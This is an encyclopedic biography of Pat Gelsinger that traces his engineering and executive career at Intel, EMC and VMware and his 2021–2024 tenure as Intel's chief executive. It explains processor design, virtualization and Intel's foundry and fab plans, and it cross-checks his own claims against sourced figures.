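# Pat Gelsinger's career: Intel, EMC, VMware, Gloo and Playground Global

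## Intel engineer and first chief technology officer, 1979–2009

Pat Gelsinger (born 1961) is an American engineer and business executive who spent most of his career at Intel, a chipmaker in Santa Clara, California. He joined Intel as a technician in 1979 and ran the design of its 80486 processor in the late 1980s. He became its first chief technology officer (CTO) in 2001 and helped lead its largest division from 2005 to 2009. He worked at the data-storage equipment maker EMC from 2009 to 2012 and headed the software company VMware from 2012 to 2021. Intel lists him as its chief executive from February 2021 to December 2024. Since March 2025 he has been executive chair (a board chair who also has a management job) and head of technology at Gloo, which sells software to churches and other faith groups. He is also a general partner at the venture capital firm Playground Global, where he helps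 choose and oversee investments.

At Intel, Gelsinger worked mostly on processors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions, such as adding two numbers. A processor works in step with a clock that ticks millions or billions of times a second. Each family of processors has its own set of instructions, and a program built for one family will not run directly on another. Intel has kept its main family, x86, compatible from one generation to the next, so new chips still run old programs. Processors consist of transistors, tiny electrical switches that a factory, or fab, prints onto discs of silicon. Each new generation of manufacturing technology, called a process node, fits more transistors into the same area. Many chip companies only design chips and pay a foundry, a business that makes other companies' chips, to manufacture them. Intel designed its processors and made them in its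 own fabs.

### From technician to chip designer

Gelsinger finished a two-year electronics degree at Lincoln Tech, a trade college in Pennsylvania, in August 1979. That October, aged 18, he started at Intel as a quality-control technician. He says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger* (2019) that he chose Intel because it would pay for more study as long as he worked at least 30 hours a week and earned B grades or better. While working at Intel, he earned a bachelor's degree at Santa Clara University and then a master's at Stanford, both in electrical engineering.

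Gelsinger moved into chip design through his work on testing. A processor of the early 1980s had more than a hundred thousand transistors, which a technician could reach only through a few dozen pins. Transistor counts were multiplying, while the number of pins grew by perhaps 20 percent a generation. Gelsinger worked out that testing a chip would soon cost more than making it. He argued for built-in self-test, an idea that engineers across the industry were then pursuing. About 3 percent of a chip's transistors would generate test patterns and compress the results into a short code, which an engineer could compare with the code from a faultless chip. Halving the cost of testing would more than pay for the extra transistors. The work earned Gelsinger his first patent and put him in daily contact with the designers of the 80286, who taught him chip design in their spare time.

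He joined the 286 team in early 1981 and within a year was the fourth engineer on the chip's successor, the 80386, which extended x86 from 16 to 32 bits (the number of binary digits a processor handles at once). He designed logic for the arithmetic unit and the instruction decoder, and took charge of tape-out, which turns the finished design into the data a fab uses to make the chip.

Intel's managers expected little of the 386, which their business plan treated as a stopgap until the 432 was ready. The 432 was a more ambitious design, incompatible with x86, and the company's senior architects were assigned to it. In InternetNews's 2008 profile *Pat Gelsinger*, the analyst Nathan Brookwood compared the 386 to a lifeboat and the 432 to an ocean liner. The 432 grew too complex and failed. The 386 succeeded, helped by the computer maker Compaq, which put it into a personal computer without waiting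 for IBM. The project convinced Gelsinger that customers would not abandon their existing software, and he based his arguments on that belief for the rest of his time as a designer.

### Andy Grove and the 486

Late in the 386 project, when he was about 23, Gelsinger briefed Intel's executives, including Gordon Moore, Robert Noyce and Andy Grove, on the tape-out. He complained to them that the company's computers crashed too often for him to finish the chip. A few days later Grove phoned to ask what he was reading and what job he wanted next, called his answers "lousy", and told him to bring better ones within a week. Gelsinger says that call began a mentorship that lasted more than 30 years.

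He resigned from Intel twice in the 1980s. The first time, midway through the 386 project, he was frustrated with how managers ran the team and had an offer from IBM that included a doctorate. Intel reorganised the team and he stayed. The second time, he had spent about a year as the first architect of the 486 and planned a doctorate at Stanford under the computer scientist John Hennessy. Grove, then Intel's president, told him that he could learn on a simulator there or "stay here and fly the jet", and offered him the post of 486 design manager. The InternetNews profile dates this to 1987, but Gelsinger remembers being 24 or 25, which fits 1986 better, since he turned 26 in March 1987. By his account, he was at least as young as anyone on the team of about 100 engineers.

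Grove was also taking a side in a technical dispute. Hennessy was a leading advocate of RISC (reduced instruction set computing), in which a processor has only simple instructions, each taking about one clock tick, and software handles the complexity. The x86 family uses the older style, CISC (complex instruction set computing), and many of Intel's own leaders thought RISC would replace it. Intel was developing its own RISC chip, the 860. According to Gelsinger, Hennessy argued that a CISC processor would never average fewer than two ticks per instruction. But Gelsinger's simulations of the 486 were already averaging 1.8 ticks.

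The two men debated in public several times. Gelsinger argued that even if a RISC chip were twice as fast as an x86 chip, x86 chips would pass that speed before the RISC chip's software was ready. Operating systems, compilers and applications for a new kind of processor took five years or more to write, while a new process node arrived about every two years and roughly doubled performance. He thought a challenger therefore had to be about ten times better, and that RISC was at most twice as good.

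RISC makers could also move to better nodes, so the argument depended on Intel's fabs staying ahead of theirs, as they did in the early 1990s. Gelsinger recalls later versions of the 486 reaching 66 and then 100 megahertz (million ticks per second) before any competitor had passed 50.

### What the 80486 changed

The 486 came out in 1989. In the journal article *The i486 CPU* (1990), John Crawford, an architect of the 386, lists its goals as full compatibility with the 386 and two to three times the performance of a 386 system at the same clock rate. The designers achieved that performance with a pipeline, a cache and a built-in floating-point unit.

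A pipeline works like an assembly line. Clemson University's *Intel 80486 ("486") Case Study* describes five stages: the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it in two steps, executes it and writes the result back. An instruction needs five ticks to pass through, but four others are in progress behind it, so at best one finishes every tick. But adding a number to a value in memory occupies the execution stage for three ticks, and when a program jumps to another place, the chip loses two ticks because it throws away the instructions it has begun to decode.

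The cache, 8 kilobytes in the 486, is a small, fast on-chip memory that stores recently used instructions and data. Without it, the pipeline would often have had to wait for main memory. The floating-point unit does arithmetic on numbers with fractions. Owners of a 386 had to buy a separate chip for this, the 387, so programmers could not count on users having one until Intel moved the circuit onto the processor.

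All this required more transistors. Gelsinger gave the Computer History Museum the counts below from memory, and joked that he had added a few so that the last number would end in 486. The timings are for an instruction that loads a number from memory and come from *Timing of Instructions*, a UMBC teaching page.

| Processor | Year | Transistors | Ticks to load a number from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
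| 80286 | 1982 | 127,000 | 5 |
| 80386 | 1985 | 282,000 | 4 |
| 80486 | 1989 | 1,204,486 | 1 |

When a 386 and a 486 both run at 25 megahertz, one of the two speeds in Intel's *i486 Microprocessor* (1989) data sheet, each tick lasts 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The load takes four ticks, or 160 nanoseconds, on the 386 and one tick on the 486, so a million loads take 0.16 seconds on the 386 and 0.04 on the 486. That fourfold gain overstates the 486's overall advantage, because it assumes that the number is already in the cache and because loads gained more than most instructions. Gelsinger's averages for whole programs are about 4 ticks per instruction on the 386 and 1.8 in simulation on the 486. At 25 megahertz, the 386 would therefore run 6.25 million instructions per second and the 486 about 13.9 million, or 2.2 times as many, which is at the lower end of Crawford's target.

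Gelsinger and Crawford shared the job of chief architect of the 486, though short biographies often give the title to Gelsinger alone. Clemson University names Crawford as chief designer and lists both men as architects of the 32-bit x86 design. Gelsinger gives a similar account. He says that Crawford knew software and compilers, while he himself knew logic and the chip's internal organisation, and that Crawford "deserves much of the credit" for bringing RISC ideas into an x86 processor. Gelsinger and two colleagues wrote a 1989 conference paper on the chip's performance and internal design, and two other engineers wrote the one on the cache and its connection to memory.

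Gelsinger's clearest contribution to the 486 project was managing it, from the hiring to the schedule. He also contributed to the design software, including an early Intel tool that turned a written description of a circuit into logic gates. Self-testing was his old speciality, and Intel (1989) advertised a self-test covering the 486's logic and cache, but the designer of that circuit is not named in any account.

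### Chief technology officer, 2001–2005

Gelsinger had mixed results in the decade between the 486 and the CTO post. He ran Intel's desktop processor business and started the Intel Developer Forum, a conference where hardware and software makers learned about Intel's plans. At Grove's request he also led ProShare, a video-conferencing product. He counted on ISDN, a digital telephone service that never became common, and he calls the product his first major failure at Intel. In the late 1990s, according to the InternetNews profile *Pat Gelsinger*, he signed Intel's agreement with the memory designer Rambus, which tied Intel to expensive memory and led some buyers to choose Intel's rival AMD. Craig Barrett, Intel's chief executive, later called the deal "a mistake". Brookwood thought the terms were lopsided but did not know whether Gelsinger had negotiated them.

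Barrett made him CTO on 25 September 2001. Intel put him in charge of a new Corporate Technology Group, which took in most of the company's research laboratories, while the business divisions kept product development (Intel, 2001). Gelsinger says that Barrett could not tell him what a CTO did, so he interviewed 50 CTOs at other companies and wrote his own job description. He insisted that the laboratories come under his budget because he thought nobody at Intel would listen to a CTO without money and staff. He also took over the patent programme and the promotion of senior engineers.

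Gelsinger stopped being CTO on 17 January 2005, when Intel moved him to the joint leadership of a new division, the Digital Enterprise Group, and had Justin Rattner run the Corporate Technology Group until the company found a replacement (Intel, 2005). Gelsinger gives the same month. Some accounts wrongly keep him in the post until 2009, the year he left Intel. He has also said that he was CTO for almost five years, but by these dates it was three years and four months. He may be counting his previous job, as CTO of a single division, the Intel Architecture Group.

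Corporate biographies also credit him with driving the creation of USB, the standard socket for connecting devices to a computer, and of Wi-Fi. Both technologies predate his time as CTO. Intel, Compaq, Microsoft and four other companies published the first USB specification in 1996, and the IEEE, an engineers' standards body, published the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997. According to the InternetNews profile, Craig Kinnie led Intel's work on USB and on PCI, an earlier standard for connecting components. Kinnie had built up the Intel Architecture Labs, and Intel thanked him for that work in the announcement that put Gelsinger in charge of them.

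Gelsinger describes his role more modestly than the biographies do, telling audiences that if they have used USB or Wi-Fi, "I worked on it". That is plausible for USB, since he ran the division responsible for Intel's desktop processors, chipsets and motherboards while the standard was being developed, but it makes him one contributor among many. For Wi-Fi, he describes helping the standard gain adoption rather than creating it. Intel sold Wi-Fi as part of Centrino, a 2003 package of laptop chips, and Gelsinger recalls making seven trips to China in one year to oppose WAPI, a rival Chinese standard.

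### The Digital Enterprise Group

Gelsinger's new job was to restore Intel's position in servers, the computers that run websites and company systems. AMD had launched its Opteron server processor in 2003. Gelsinger says that Intel's share of x86 servers then fell from about 97 percent into the sixties, and that the average price of its server chips halved. He became the division's sole head in May 2005, when his co-manager left (Intel, *Pat Gelsinger To Head Digital Enterprise Group*, 2005).

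For years designers had made processors faster by raising the clock speed, which also made them hotter. Gelsinger had warned in a paper that the heat per unit of area was on course to rival the sun's. Under his plan, Intel therefore began putting several processing units, or cores, on one chip instead of continuing to raise the speed of a single core. As part of the plan, Intel also adopted a schedule known as tick-tock, in which a new process node and a new design arrive in alternate years so that engineers never have to debug both at once.

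Gelsinger says that by 2009 Intel's server market share and prices were higher than before AMD's Opteron. Outside figures are consistent with his claim but don't confirm it. The Reuters article *Intel Reshuffles Management, Loses Gelsinger to EMC* (Baldwin and Finkle, 2009) cites a market estimate that gave Intel 80.6 percent of all microprocessors in mid-2009 and AMD 11.5 percent, but the estimate does not separate servers from personal computers. Gelsinger's division brought in 55 percent of Intel's $38 billion revenue in 2008.

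### Larrabee and Nvidia

The last big project he started there was Larrabee, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs, had released CUDA, software that let programmers use them for work other than graphics. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger, part 2* (2019), he says he saw this as a danger because Intel lost business whenever an important kind of computing developed outside x86. Larrabee was Intel's response, with a large number of x86 cores meant for both graphics and scientific computing. It was the last of ten goals he had set himself for the division, and the only one unfinished when he left in 2009. Intel cancelled it soon afterwards.

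Gelsinger believes the cancellation changed the industry. GPUs later became the main hardware for AI, and he said in 2019 that Nvidia would be a quarter of its size if Intel had persisted. His own account gives reasons for doubt. He concedes that the graphics programme was struggling, that nobody on it was thinking about AI in today's sense, and that Larrabee needed several more generations of chips and software. He estimates the remaining work at two or three years in one part of the interview, but says in another that it took Nvidia ten. Intel balked at two or three years, so it might well have given up before ten even if he had stayed.

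In July 2026, at the RAISE Summit, an AI conference in Paris (Yang, 2026, *Pat Gelsinger*), he described Intel's attitude less kindly. *Intel's Former CEO Gelsinger Admits Firm 'Scoffed' at NVIDIA's GPUs* (Zafar, 2026) quotes him as saying of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that when Intel was at its strongest "we sort of scoffed at his machines" as something for gamers. The remark is hard to reconcile with the 2019 account, in which Intel saw the threat and began to build a response. Both can be true if the scoffing came first, or if it came from colleagues who never believed in Larrabee, but Gelsinger did not date the scoffing and said "we".

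### Why he left in 2009

On 14 September 2009 Intel merged its two main product divisions under Sean Maloney and Dadi Perlmutter. Gelsinger was joining EMC, and Intel (2009) wrote in the same announcement that he had decided to leave "to pursue other opportunities".

Gelsinger describes leaving Intel as a painful decision that he made freely. By his account, he had offers from both Intel and EMC, took a sabbatical to think, and chose EMC because its chief executive, Joe Tucci, promised to prepare him for the top job. Reporters at the time thought Intel had done more to push him out than this account suggests. Patrizio (2009), in *Intel Reorg Pushes Veteran Gelsinger to EMC*, wrote that the merger had left him without a position, and Brookwood concluded that he had dropped out of the line of succession at Intel. Intel had passed him over for chief executive in 2005, when it chose Paul Otellini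 (Fortune, 2021), and in 2008 he was still telling InternetNews that he wanted "a shot at running the company".

Intel's spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, denied the link, calling the departure "independent of the organizational changes" in a statement that Digital Trends carried. He told Baldwin and Finkle that Intel had offered Gelsinger "a role" in the new structure, which matches Gelsinger's memory of an offer to stay. But Mulloy would not say what the role was, and the merged division already had two heads, both of whom outranked Gelsinger.

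## EMC and VMware, 2009–2021

### EMC's products business

EMC, based in Hopkinton, Massachusetts, sold storage arrays, which are cabinets of disks with their own controlling computers, where companies keep the data their servers use. It had also acquired businesses in other fields, including computer security (RSA), document management (Documentum) and backup. EMC's company profile *Pat Gelsinger* gives its 2009 revenue as $14 billion and its workforce as about 43,000. Gelsinger joined in September 2009 as president and chief operating officer of Information Infrastructure Products. The title was new, according to Xconomy's *EMC Snags Intel Exec, Shuffles Top Office to Deliver Blended Technologies*, and came with a reorganisation meant to integrate EMC's separate businesses. He ran every product line except VMware, the software company in which EMC held a majority stake.

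Tucci had promised to prepare Gelsinger for the top job, and EMC hired a Columbia finance professor to tutor him for a year, Gelsinger told the Computer History Museum. EMC was less definite about the succession in public. It announced that Tucci would stay as chief executive through 2012 and placed Gelsinger in an executive office with Howard Elias, who ran services, and David Goulden, the finance chief (StorageNewsletter, *Pat Gelsinger President and COO, Information Infrastructure Products, at EMC*). StorageNewsletter counted all three as candidates, and Robertson (2009), in *Chief of Intel's biggest division heads to EMC*, also expected Gelsinger to face competition. Gelsinger never got the job, which Tucci still held in 2015 when EMC began looking for a merger partner.

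Gelsinger's main task was to stop NetApp, a rival storage maker, from taking EMC's customers. He thought EMC had too many scattered products and too little new engineering. EMC bought Isilon to strengthen its file storage, and its sales force pushed Data Domain's backup systems. EMC (2009) announced its majority ownership of Data Domain on 20 July, eight weeks before Gelsinger arrived. His role was to integrate the company, though he remembers it as his first major acquisition at EMC.

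Gelsinger said that EMC gained 10 to 15 percentage points of storage market share in three years and that its stock-market value rose 60 percent. EMC (2012) forecast revenue of $22 billion for 2012, over 50 percent more than in 2009. The forecast supports his account of growth but not the market-share figure, because it includes revenue from VMware and the businesses EMC had bought.

### The move to VMware

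EMC had bought VMware for $625 million in 2004. In 2007 it sold some of the shares to the public but kept about 87 percent of them and control of the company, according to VMware's *Amendment No.6 to Form S-1*. Diane Greene, VMware's co-founder and chief executive, wanted more independence than EMC would give her. In 2008 the board replaced her with Paul Maritz, a former Microsoft executive.

On 17 July 2012 EMC announced that Maritz would become its chief strategist, Goulden would become its president, and Gelsinger would take over VMware on 1 September. Tucci cited Gelsinger's record of running large organisations and his knowledge of the companies that build on x86. Gelsinger explains the change by saying that Maritz was a visionary, but VMware had grown large enough to need an operational manager.

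VMware's software had to work with everybody's hardware, including hardware from EMC's competitors. In his first days in the job, Gelsinger appeared on stage with NetApp's chief executive at a NetApp customer event. He says EMC's sales force then sent thousands of emails calling him a traitor.

### How virtualization works

In the late 1990s, companies usually ran each application on its own server so that a fault in one could not disturb another. Most of those servers sat idle most of the time. Virtualization lets one physical computer run as several separate ones, so applications can share a machine and still be kept apart.

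The server first starts a hypervisor, software that controls the processor, memory, disks and network connections. The hypervisor then creates virtual machines and gives each one a share of the memory, processor time and storage. The customer installs an operating system and applications in each virtual machine as if it were a real computer. Most instructions go straight to the processor. When an operating system tries to change something that affects the whole server, such as the layout of memory, the hypervisor intercepts the attempt and applies the change only to that virtual machine. Seventeen x86 instructions could not be intercepted this way, and many engineers considered x86 impractical to virtualize. VMware's founders solved the problem by rewriting the troublesome code as it ran.

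Suppose a company has ten servers, each busy 10 percent of the time. With VMware's software, two servers of the same kind could do all that work at 50 percent each, with room for busy periods, and the company would no longer need to buy, power, cool and house the other eight. It could also move a running virtual machine to another server while technicians repair the first. VMware made its money from software licences and maintenance contracts.

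### The threat from public clouds

VMware's growth was already slowing when Gelsinger arrived, from 32 percent in 2011 to 22 percent in 2012. Companies had virtualized many of their servers, and a new kind of competitor, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was growing quickly. AWS rented out virtual machines in its own data centres, an arrangement known as a public cloud. Gelsinger thinks customers came because it was easy, since a developer who might wait 90 days for a machine from the company's IT department could get one from Amazon the same day with a credit card. He dismisses the early claim that AWS was cheaper. VMware sold licences for companies' own servers, so it lost potential business when applications went to Amazon instead.

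Gelsinger thinks VMware could have built that business first. It had the underlying technology, he says, but was doing too well in its customers' own data centres to put the rest together.

### Virtual networks

One answer was to make companies' own data centres as flexible as Amazon's. A customer could create a virtual machine in moments, but connecting it safely might still mean reconfiguring switches and firewalls by hand. Nicira, a start-up founded in 2007, recreated those devices in software, so a virtual machine's connections and security rules could move with it.

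VMware announced on 23 July 2012 that it would buy Nicira for about $1.2 billion. Maritz was still chief executive, although EMC had named Gelsinger as his successor six days earlier. Gelsinger therefore inherited the deal, but he can take credit for building the technology into a product line called NSX. In its annual report for the year to January 2020, VMware (2020) still listed NSX among its main areas of investment, along with vSAN, which pools the disks in a group of servers. A year later, Converge Digest reported single-digit percentage declines for both products in the last quarter before Gelsinger left.

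### Competing with Amazon, then joining it

Gelsinger's other answer was a VMware public cloud. The company opened it to early customers in May 2013 and later named it vCloud Air. Customers could run the same virtual machines there as in their own data centres. But Amazon was six or seven years ahead, and its growth was accelerating. Gelsinger recalls people asking whether VMware would spend the billions needed to compete, and he came to share their doubts. He says Microsoft and Google already had data centres and networks for their other services, while a software company with $4 billion in revenue could not hide a couple of billion in capital spending. In mid-2017, VMware sold the business to OVH, a French cloud company, at a loss of $104 million.

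By then he had made a deal with Amazon under which VMware's software runs on Amazon's servers, and customers can move virtual machines between those servers and their own. VMware collects revenue without paying for data centres. Gelsinger had once told an audience that using Amazon was stupid. He says VMware's board held seven "last and final" meetings on the partnership before approving it. Revenue from the service nearly doubled in the year to his last quarter, according to Converge Digest, which gives no dollar amount.

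A deeper objection to his strategy was that customers would eventually move nearly everything to public clouds, which would make a mixture of public and private only a stage on the way. Gelsinger replied in 2019 with three reasons for companies to keep their own computers:

- **Delay:** a robot arm that must respond within 20 milliseconds cannot wait for a distant data centre.
- **Cost:** sending and storing everything a surveillance camera records is expensive.
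- **Law:** some governments require certain data to stay in the country.

Gelsinger estimated that public clouds ran about 25 percent of computing workloads and expected their share to settle near 50 percent, though he acknowledged that others forecast 70 percent.

Gelsinger forecast that the private share of workloads would fall from three-quarters to half, and VMware earned more than 90 percent of its revenue from private workloads. He was still optimistic because he expected total workloads to grow from about 175 million to more than a billion within a decade. That would mean at least 500 million private workloads, nearly four times the number in 2019. If the total grew much more slowly, the shift would hurt VMware.

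### Containers and security

Containers posed a different problem. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares an operating system with other containers, so it is lighter than a virtual machine and does not always need a hypervisor. In late 2018 VMware bought Heptio, which specialized in the container-management software Kubernetes, and in December 2019 it bought Pivotal.

Some of the products VMware acquired with Pivotal had originally been its own. Gelsinger, Tucci and Maritz had formed the company in 2013 from software-development products belonging to VMware and EMC, and Maritz then ran it. The acquisition cost VMware $2.9 billion in cash, shares and money owed to dissenting shareholders. Pivotal brought in $777 million of revenue in the year to January 2020 but reduced VMware's operating income by $287 million.

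In October 2019 VMware also bought Carbon Black, whose software detects attacks on computers. Gelsinger planned to build security into the systems that customers already ran instead of selling it as an extra, and VMware (2020) announced a version of Carbon Black built into vSphere, its main virtualization product. These purchases came too late in his tenure to judge him by their results. VMware expected them to raise subscription revenue and lower its profit margin at first.

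### Dell's purchase of EMC

EMC's storage business was stagnating by 2015. Gelsinger says the company considered giving its VMware shares to its own shareholders, or merging with HP, Cisco or Dell. It chose Dell, which completed the purchase in 2016. In the meantime, VMware's share price halved, to a low of $43.58, and rumours spread that Gelsinger was about to lose his job. He received one on his phone while sitting next to Michael Dell, and showed it to him. In January 2016 VMware announced about 800 job cuts.

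VMware kept its stock-market listing, its own management and its dealings with competing hardware makers, and Gelsinger describes it as independent. But Dell firmly controlled the company. In January 2020 Dell held 80.9 percent of the shares and enough votes to choose all nine directors, and Michael Dell chaired the board. However, a 2018 agreement restricted Dell's power to delist VMware without the approval of independent directors.

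Dell benefited financially from controlling VMware. In December 2018, VMware paid a special dividend of $11 billion, and Dell was entitled to nearly $9 billion of it through its stake of about 80 percent. VMware's cash and short-term investments fell from $11.7 billion to $3.6 billion that year. Dell was also the majority owner of Pivotal when VMware bought that company.

In return, VMware gained a powerful sales channel through Dell. Its revenue from products resold by Dell rose from $1.5 billion in fiscal 2018 to $3.3 billion in fiscal 2020 (each fiscal year ended around the start of February of that year). That increase was about 74 percent of VMware's total growth over the two years, although some of those customers would have bought the software from another seller. Dell gave up its stake in November 2021, after Gelsinger left for Intel, and the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware in 2023.

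### How much VMware grew

Some biographies say VMware's revenue doubled under Gelsinger, and others say it almost tripled. VMware's *Annual Report* (2022) gives revenue of $11.77 billion for fiscal 2021, which ended two weeks after VMware announced his departure. The starting figure is less obvious because he took over in September. The table uses annual totals from VMware (2012) and VMware (2013). The middle row adds the last quarter of 2011 to the first nine months of 2012, which come from a quarterly report also cited as VMware (2013).

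| Starting period | Revenue | Growth to fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $3.77 billion | 3.1 times |
| Year to September 2012 | $4.37 billion | 2.7 times |
| 2012 | $4.61 billion | 2.6 times |

"Almost tripled" is therefore more accurate than "doubled". Gelsinger recalled that revenue was below $4 billion when he arrived, but that figure fits 2011, not the year he joined. Growth did not pick up immediately. Revenue in the first nine months of 2013 was 12 percent higher than a year earlier, though the transfer of products to Pivotal that spring may explain some of the slowdown.

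Acquisitions account for part of the increase. Pivotal's contribution is the easiest to separate because Dell controlled both companies, so accounting rules required VMware to restate earlier years as if they had always been combined. VMware (2020) reported revenue of $10.81 billion for fiscal 2020, its first year above $10 billion, or $10.03 billion without Pivotal. If Pivotal brought in the same amount the next year, revenue from the rest of VMware reached about 2.4 times its 2012 level. That still includes Carbon Black and AirWatch, a phone-management company that VMware bought in 2014 for $1.54 billion, so VMware's original business grew less.

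In Gelsinger's last years, VMware also held back finished orders at the end of good quarters and booked them in the next, according to *In the Matter of VMware, Inc* (2022), an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator. The held orders grew to about $409 million by the end of fiscal 2019, then shrank to $4 million over fiscal 2020 as business slowed. Without them, VMware would have missed its revenue forecast for the first quarter of fiscal 2020. The SEC found that VMware had misled investors by not explaining the practice, and VMware settled without admitting or denying the findings. The company was the only respondent, but its written policy required senior managers to discuss the holds each quarter. The practice makes fiscal 2020 look better than it was. It hardly affects the table, since all unfilled orders came to only $93 million at the end of fiscal 2021.

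Gelsinger said in 2019 that shareholders had earned about 50 percent a year over the previous four years or so. Based on VMware's figures, the return to February 2019 was about 46 percent a year from the end of 2015, when the Dell deal had depressed the share price, and about 21 percent a year from the end of 2014. From the end of 2014 to January 2021, $100 invested in VMware shares grew to about $201 with dividends reinvested. The same amount grew to $204 in the S&P 500 index of large American companies and $447 in that index's systems-software companies.

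## Chief executive of Intel, 2021–2024

### Intel's position in early 2021

Intel announced on 13 January 2021 that Gelsinger would replace Bob Swan as chief executive, and he started on 15 February. The company was still very profitable, but its fabs had lost their lead. Its 10-nanometre node had reached volume production in 2019, about three years late, and in July 2020 Swan told investors that the 7-nanometre node would also be late. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, was already making 5-nanometre chips. Node names are marketing labels, and Intel's 10-nanometre node was roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre one, but Intel was still a generation behind. AMD and Nvidia, which own no fabs, could order their chips from TSMC.

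Two weeks before the announcement, the activist hedge fund Third Point (2020) published a letter to Intel's chairman. Intel's shareholders had lost 19.4 percent that year, while an index of chip companies had gained 50.8 percent. The fund exaggerated in saying that Intel had been stuck at 14 nanometres since 2013, because an Intel fab in Arizona was by then making 10-nanometre processors. Third Point mainly asked the board to consider whether Intel should keep both designing and making chips. Intel had been slow to respond to investors who wanted it to outsource more manufacturing, as Herbst-Bayliss and Nellis (2020) reported for Reuters. Third Point also noted that Apple, Microsoft and Amazon were designing their own chips and having them made in East Asia, and it urged Intel to compete for that work. Gelsinger rejected a break-up and made seeking outside customers central to his plan.

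### The plan

He presented the plan on 23 March 2021 as IDM 2.0, after "integrated device manufacturer", a company that makes the chips it designs. Intel would continue to make most of its products in its own fabs (Intel, 2021), but would buy more manufacturing from outside foundries, including, from 2023, parts of its main PC and server processors. This was practical because Intel had begun to assemble processors from several small pieces of silicon, called tiles, which can come from different fabs. A new division, Intel Foundry Services, would make chips for other companies, including chips based on Arm and RISC-V, two rivals of x86.

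These parts depended on one another. Each new node costs billions of dollars to develop, and Intel needed foundry orders to spread that cost over more chips than it could sell itself. Buying from TSMC would keep Intel's products competitive until its own nodes caught up, but it also left fewer tiles for Intel's fabs to make. Many potential foundry customers competed with Intel and would have to trust it with their designs.

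Gelsinger also needed TSMC's goodwill, and he strained it by warning publicly against depending on chip factories in Taiwan. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TSMC had responded by withdrawing a discount of about 40 percent.

### Five nodes in four years

In July 2021 Gelsinger promised that Intel would deliver five process nodes by 2025. At its old pace of one every two to three years, this would have taken at least a decade. Intel had to offer a node that would match or beat TSMC's by the time customers' chips were ready, because chip designers choose a foundry two or three years before a product goes on sale and design the chip for one node. Moving the chip to another foundry means redoing much of the work.

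The middle column below comes from the schedule that Intel (2021) published that month.

| Node | Schedule in 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | PC processors in 2021, server processors in production in early 2022 | PC processors on time; server processors launched in January 2023 |
| Intel 4 | Ready in late 2022, products in 2023 | First PC processor in December 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Ready in the second half of 2023 | First server processors in June 2024 |
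| 20A | Production to grow in 2024 | Intel dropped it in September 2024 |
| 18A | Early 2025 | Volume production in late 2025, laptops on sale in January 2026 |

*Intel's Process Roadmap to 2025* (Cutress, 2021) described the schedule as five generations of technology, but they were not equal steps. Intel 7 was an improved version of the 10-nanometre node under a new name, Intel 3 refined Intel 4, and 18A refined 20A. The two big changes were in Intel 4 and 20A. Intel's engineers adopted extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer patterns, for Intel 4, and planned to change both the transistor and the way power reaches it for 20A.

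In Intel's new transistor, called RibbonFET, the gate that switches the current on and off surrounds the channel. This controls the current better than the older design, in which the gate touches the channel on three sides. PowerVia moves the power wires to the back of the silicon, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. Intel was taking on both changes at once after failing for years to deliver less ambitious nodes on time.

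Intel promised smaller efficiency gains from the earlier nodes: 10 to 15 percent more performance per watt from Intel 7, about 20 percent from Intel 4 and about 18 percent from Intel 3. Multiplied together, these gains would let a chip do 56 to 63 percent more work with the same power.

When Intel dropped 20A, it moved the engineers to 18A and bought the main parts of its next desktop processor from TSMC. That saved money, but Intel had announced Qualcomm as a customer for 20A in 2021. Gelsinger had said in February 2024, "I've bet the whole company on 18A." That August, Intel announced that its first two 18A processors had started up and run operating systems without modification. This was good evidence that the designs worked, but it did not show how many usable chips Intel could get from each wafer (a disc of silicon), which determines cost.

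### Fabs before customers

A leading-edge fab takes three to five years to build and equip. A chip designer will not commit an important product to a foundry that may lack the capacity, so Intel could not wait for orders before starting construction. As a compromise, Gelsinger put up the buildings early and delayed buying most of the machines, which cost far more.

The risk comes from fixed costs. If a fab costs $10 billion, half the budget of Intel's first Arizona project, and Intel spreads that cost over eight years, the charge is $1.25 billion a year whether the fab is busy or idle. That comes to $5,000 per wafer if the fab makes 250,000 wafers a year, and $10,000 if it makes half as many. At the lower output, Intel would have to charge more than a busy competitor or sell at a loss.

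| Site | First announcement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | March 2021: about $20 billion for two fabs, production from 2024 | First fab began volume production of 18A in late 2025 |
| Ohio | January 2022: more than $20 billion for two fabs, production from 2025 | In February 2025 Intel moved the start to 2030 or 2031 |
| Magdeburg, Germany | March 2022: €17 billion for two fabs, production from 2027 | Budget rose to over €30 billion in 2023; Intel paused it in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025 |

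SiliconANGLE's *In strategic shift, Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger will spend $20B* (2021) gives the Arizona start date. Fierce Sensors reported the first wafer from Fab 52, one of the two Arizona fabs, in spring 2025, so even the most successful project was about a year late. Gelsinger had talked of spending up to $100 billion in Ohio over a decade. Germany had offered €9.9 billion in subsidies for Magdeburg.

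Intel also raised money by selling investors stakes in individual fabs. In 2022, Brookfield agreed to fund 49 percent of the Arizona expansion, whose budget had grown to $30 billion by then. In 2024, Apollo paid $11 billion for 49 percent of a joint venture around an Irish fab. These deals reduced the cash Intel needed at the time, but gave the investors part of the fabs' future earnings.

Gelsinger also tried to buy foundry experience. In February 2022 Intel agreed to pay $5.4 billion for Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry that already served outside customers. Chinese regulators did not approve the purchase in time, and Intel paid Tower $353 million when Intel abandoned the deal in August 2023.

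### The CHIPS and Science Act

Gelsinger was one of the most visible lobbyists for the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip production. He was a guest at President Biden's State of the Union address in March 2022, where Biden used the Ohio project to press Congress for the bill. When the bill stalled that June, Intel postponed its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio and blamed the delay in funding. Biden signed the act on 9 August. It set aside $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in fabs. Many other chipmakers had also lobbied for it, and a pandemic chip shortage had already persuaded many members of Congress.

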